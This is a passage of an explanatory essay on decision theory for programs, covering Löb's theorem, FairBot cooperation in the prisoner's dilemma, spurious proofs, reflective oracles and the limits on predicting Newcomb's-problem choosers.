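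The thread links to at least two posts that describe such programs. The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, about what each answer pays, and returns the answer with the highest payoff it found. It always halts because there are only finitely many possible proofs to check. It also gives the right answer in Newcomb's problem, as long as the length limit is high enough and the formal system proves only truths. With a high enough limit, the agent finds the easy proof that returning 1 pays $1,000,000. To return 2 instead, it would need a proof that returning 2 pays at least $1,000,000. But an agent that returned 2 would get only $1,000, so the system would have proved something false.

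The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* also returns 1 if its formal system proves only true statements. But it halts only in a world that contains a halting oracle, so no ordinary computer could run it.

Both posts deal with Newcomb's problem, not Problem 1. Another commenter complained that several formalisations were only "90% of a proof". The missing part is short because both lines of `tdt_utility` call the same program with the same input, which makes it the same as Newcomb's problem. The thread's claim that these programs halt with the right answer is therefore correct for a TDT agent with a limit on proof length.

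The posts establish less about the other people who might be in the room. A program `you` that always returns 2 gets $1,001,000 without any reasoning. But to prove how much is in box B, a program first has to prove that `tdt` returns 1. The obvious proof follows `tdt`'s entire search, so it is far longer than any proof `tdt` considers. An agent with the same limit as `tdt` might not find a proof.

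### Löb's theorem

When two programs wait for proofs about each other, the outcome often depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can also prove P. For example, if the system could prove "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2", it could also prove that 1 = 2.

The argument uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P". L can refer to itself in the same way as a program that builds its own text. Suppose the system proves "if P is provable, then P".

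1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable, because that is what L means.
2. The proof of L is a finite text that the system can check, so "L is provable" is also provable.
3. Combining these gives a proof of P. By the assumption about the system, P is then true.
4. The first three steps prove that if L is provable, then P. That is L itself, so L is provable, and P follows.

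### Cooperation on proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, apply Löb's theorem to programs that read each other's source code. Their FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two programs that ran each other would never finish, but two FairBots both cooperate. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates, which makes P true. This reasoning is itself a proof of "if P is provable, then P", so Löb's theorem implies that P is provable. Both FairBots therefore find the proofs they need and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

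One might wrongly expect each FairBot to wait for the other until both gave up and defected. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and that all of them gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

Mutual defection seems just as consistent as mutual cooperation, but FairBot's rule favours cooperation because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default. If we reverse the rule, so that each program defects when it finds a proof that the other defects and otherwise cooperates, the same argument shows that both defect.

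The endless chain of simulations in Problem 1 allowed both "all take one" and "all take both". Rules about provability avoid this ambiguity. Barasz and colleagues define a modal agent as one whose choice depends only on what is provable about its opponent's behaviour towards it and towards certain simpler agents. They prove that when two modal agents meet, only one pair of choices is consistent with their rules. A computer can calculate this pair without running the agents or searching for proofs.

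The calculation proceeds in stages. At stage 0, every proof search counts as successful. At each later stage, a search succeeds if the statement to be proved was true at all earlier stages. The choices eventually stop changing, and these final choices are the ones the agents actually make.

| Program and opponent | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
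| FairBot against a program that always defects | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| The reversed program against a copy of itself | defects | defects | defects | defects |

If the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, whereas Oesterheld's `grounded` sometimes does. With the payoffs from the previous section, an opponent can therefore get at most 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Two FairBots get this payoff, so they form a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives their cooperation in the same way.

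Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or search for proofs in different formal systems. Tennenholtz's program, by contrast, cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

FairBot gives up 2 points against a program that always cooperates, because it could have defected. PrudentBot, another program from Barasz and colleagues, avoids this loss by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects, a test that FairBot passes and a program that always cooperates fails. The search for this second proof needs stronger axioms than the first. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates, and showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own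 consistency, so PrudentBot's second search includes that consistency as an extra axiom.

No modal agent is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Their example TrollBot cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with a program that always defects.

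### Proof searches with a limit

A real computer can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch considers a FairBot that checks only proofs shorter than k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. He proves a version of Löb's theorem for such searches. It implies that two of these programs cooperate with each other whenever k is large enough, but it doesn't specify how large k must be.

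Neither program has to follow the other's whole search. With 100 possible characters, there are about 10¹⁹⁹⁸ texts shorter than 1,000 characters, so a proof that went through all of them would far exceed the length limit. But a single general proof covers every sufficiently large k. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, and the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of k. The proof therefore fits within the limit once k is large enough, although finding it by trying every text could still take impossibly long.

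Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Each program must allow longer proofs when its opponent has longer source code, because the proofs have to mention that code. Both then cooperate once their limits on proof length are high enough, even if the limits differ.

The balance of computing power also matters in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the chooser has much more than the predictor and uses it to work out what the predictor did before considering its own options. Once it knows whether the opaque box is full, it treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor can find a short proof that a chooser with this code always takes both, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The chooser gets $1,000, whereas one that ignored the calculation and took only the opaque box could have got $1,000,000.

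### Valid proofs that lead to bad choices

Löb's theorem can also make an agent choose foolishly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10. It spends some time looking for a proof that compares the two payoffs. If it finds one in which $5 is the better choice, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". If P is provable and the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and a conditional with a false premise is true. So if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that P is provable. The agent therefore takes the $5, and searching longer wouldn't change that.

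The agent goes wrong because it acts on one proof without looking for others. The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* would take the $10. It would find the easy proof that doing so pays $10, and it could prefer the $5 only if it had a proof that the $5 paid at least as much. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a case where the agent relies on a separate program for a proof. The proof is valid, but the agent gets a utility of 5 instead of 10. So whether an agent chooses well depends on which proofs it looks for and how it uses them, as well as on whether they are valid.

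### Reflective oracles

Provability gives definite answers about FairBot, but a chooser may also randomise or react to the prediction itself. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a different tool for such cases in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program return 1 with a probability above 50%?", where the program may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below. If it is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

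This exception lets the oracle handle a contrary program, which asks whether it will itself return 1 with a probability above 50% and then does the opposite. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would never return 1, and always answering no would be wrong because the program would always return 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, in which case random answers are allowed. A relative of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the oracle's answers about all programs that consult it can be consistent at once.

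The oracle would be a powerful predictor of agents that randomise. Ten questions, each halving the range of possible values, would find the probability that an agent takes one box to within 0.1%. Estimating it that precisely by simulation could take about 250,000 runs. But the oracle can't guarantee Nozick's rule of filling the box only for agents that are certain to take just that one. Such an agent has exactly zero probability of taking both boxes, and when the predictor asks whether that probability is above zero, the oracle may answer either way.

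| Method of prediction | Does a consistent answer exist? | Is it the only one? |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent copies the other's choice | yes | no |
| One agent copies the other, which does the opposite | no | – |
| Modal agents respond to what is provable | yes | yes |
| Programs consult a reflective oracle | yes | not always |

A reflective oracle also differs from Löb's theorem in its effect on cooperation. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano show that CDT agents who use the oracle to predict each other play a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, both therefore defect.

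No ordinary program could be a reflective oracle, even with access to random numbers. If one were, a contrary program could calculate how likely the oracle was to answer yes when asked whether the contrary program would return 1. It would then return 0 if yes was the likelier answer and 1 otherwise. Its chance of returning 1 would no longer be at the threshold, so the oracle would have to answer correctly every time, but the program would always make that answer wrong. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a computer can approach a reflective oracle through an endless series of improving guesses. There is no general way to tell when a guess is good enough, so this doesn't give a finite predictor.

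### No program can predict every program

The halting problem limits even predictors that never reveal their predictions. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Rice's theorem extends this to any question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all of them. So no program can determine, for every program, whether it takes one box.

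A predictor can't both always finish and be right about every chooser that reaches a decision. If a predictor always finished, a chooser like Scriven's could run it on the chooser's own code and do the opposite of what it predicted. A predictor that runs the chooser is right about every deterministic chooser that decides, but if the chooser never stops, neither does the predictor.

A predictor can therefore be perfect only for a particular class of choosers. Omega can run a program for a billion steps, which is enough to predict any deterministic program that decides within that limit. A program that tried to defy Omega by repeating this prediction would need more than a billion steps, so it would be outside the class. Modal agents form another class, for which the calculation by stages always finishes.

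Wolpert uses Rice's theorem to show that many questions about universes that simulate each other, or themselves, are undecidable. Under his conditions a universe can simulate itself, so a predictor can be part of the world it predicts without contradiction. But Omega needs its answer before the chooser acts, so a complete simulation that lags behind the world is useless. Omega can avoid this problem by leaving itself out and simulating only the chooser and the room.

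### Where CDT needs a simulated chooser

EDT, TDT and UDT recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem whether an accurate predictor simulates the agent or proves what it will do. CDT recommends taking one box only if the agent might be a simulation. If the predictor uses a short proof, there is no simulation that the agent could be, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

| Predictor's method | CDT | EDT, TDT and UDT |
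|---|---|---|
| Runs the chooser once | one box, if the chooser cares about the real money | one box |
| Finds a short proof | both | one box |
| Writes out every step of the chooser's run as a proof | depends on whether this counts as a simulation | one box |
| Asks a reflective oracle | both, if the oracle runs nothing | one box |

The third row is a hard case because such a proof contains everything that happens in a run. It is hard to see why writing the steps down as a proof should make a difference to a functionalist like Neal. Wolpert goes further and holds that when a universe simulates itself, it is meaningless to ask which instance is really you. A chooser who agreed could not give separate credences to being real and being simulated, which CDT's calculation requires.

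A chooser usually won't know which method the predictor used. With the usual sums, CDT recommends taking one box to both halfers and thirders if they think there is at least a 0.2% chance that the predictor simulates them.

Critch finds the same difficulty for CDT in the prisoner's dilemma. Two FairBots run on separate computers and print their choices at the same time. Neither's output affects the other's, so by causal reasoning either would do better to print "defect" and collect 5. But no program can collect 5 against FairBot, because FairBot would find no proof that a defecting program cooperates, and would defect too. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives a simpler example of CDT scoring badly, in which two identical deterministic agents play the game once and each knows that the other is identical.

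A CDT program has a causal reason to cooperate with `grounded`. `grounded` usually runs its opponent before choosing, so the program may be the simulated copy. If `grounded` skips the run 5% of the time, a thirder's credence in being simulated is about 49%. Cooperating raises the program's payoff by at least 3 if the program is simulated and lowers it by at most 2 if the program is real, so CDT recommends cooperating. FairBot rewards cooperation just as reliably, but CDT recommends defecting against it because FairBot doesn't run its opponent.

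The recommendation is different for a person choosing which program to submit. Submitting a program that provably cooperates causes FairBot to cooperate, because the program's text affects what FairBot can prove. A person who follows CDT would therefore submit such a program, although a program that followed CDT during the game would defect.
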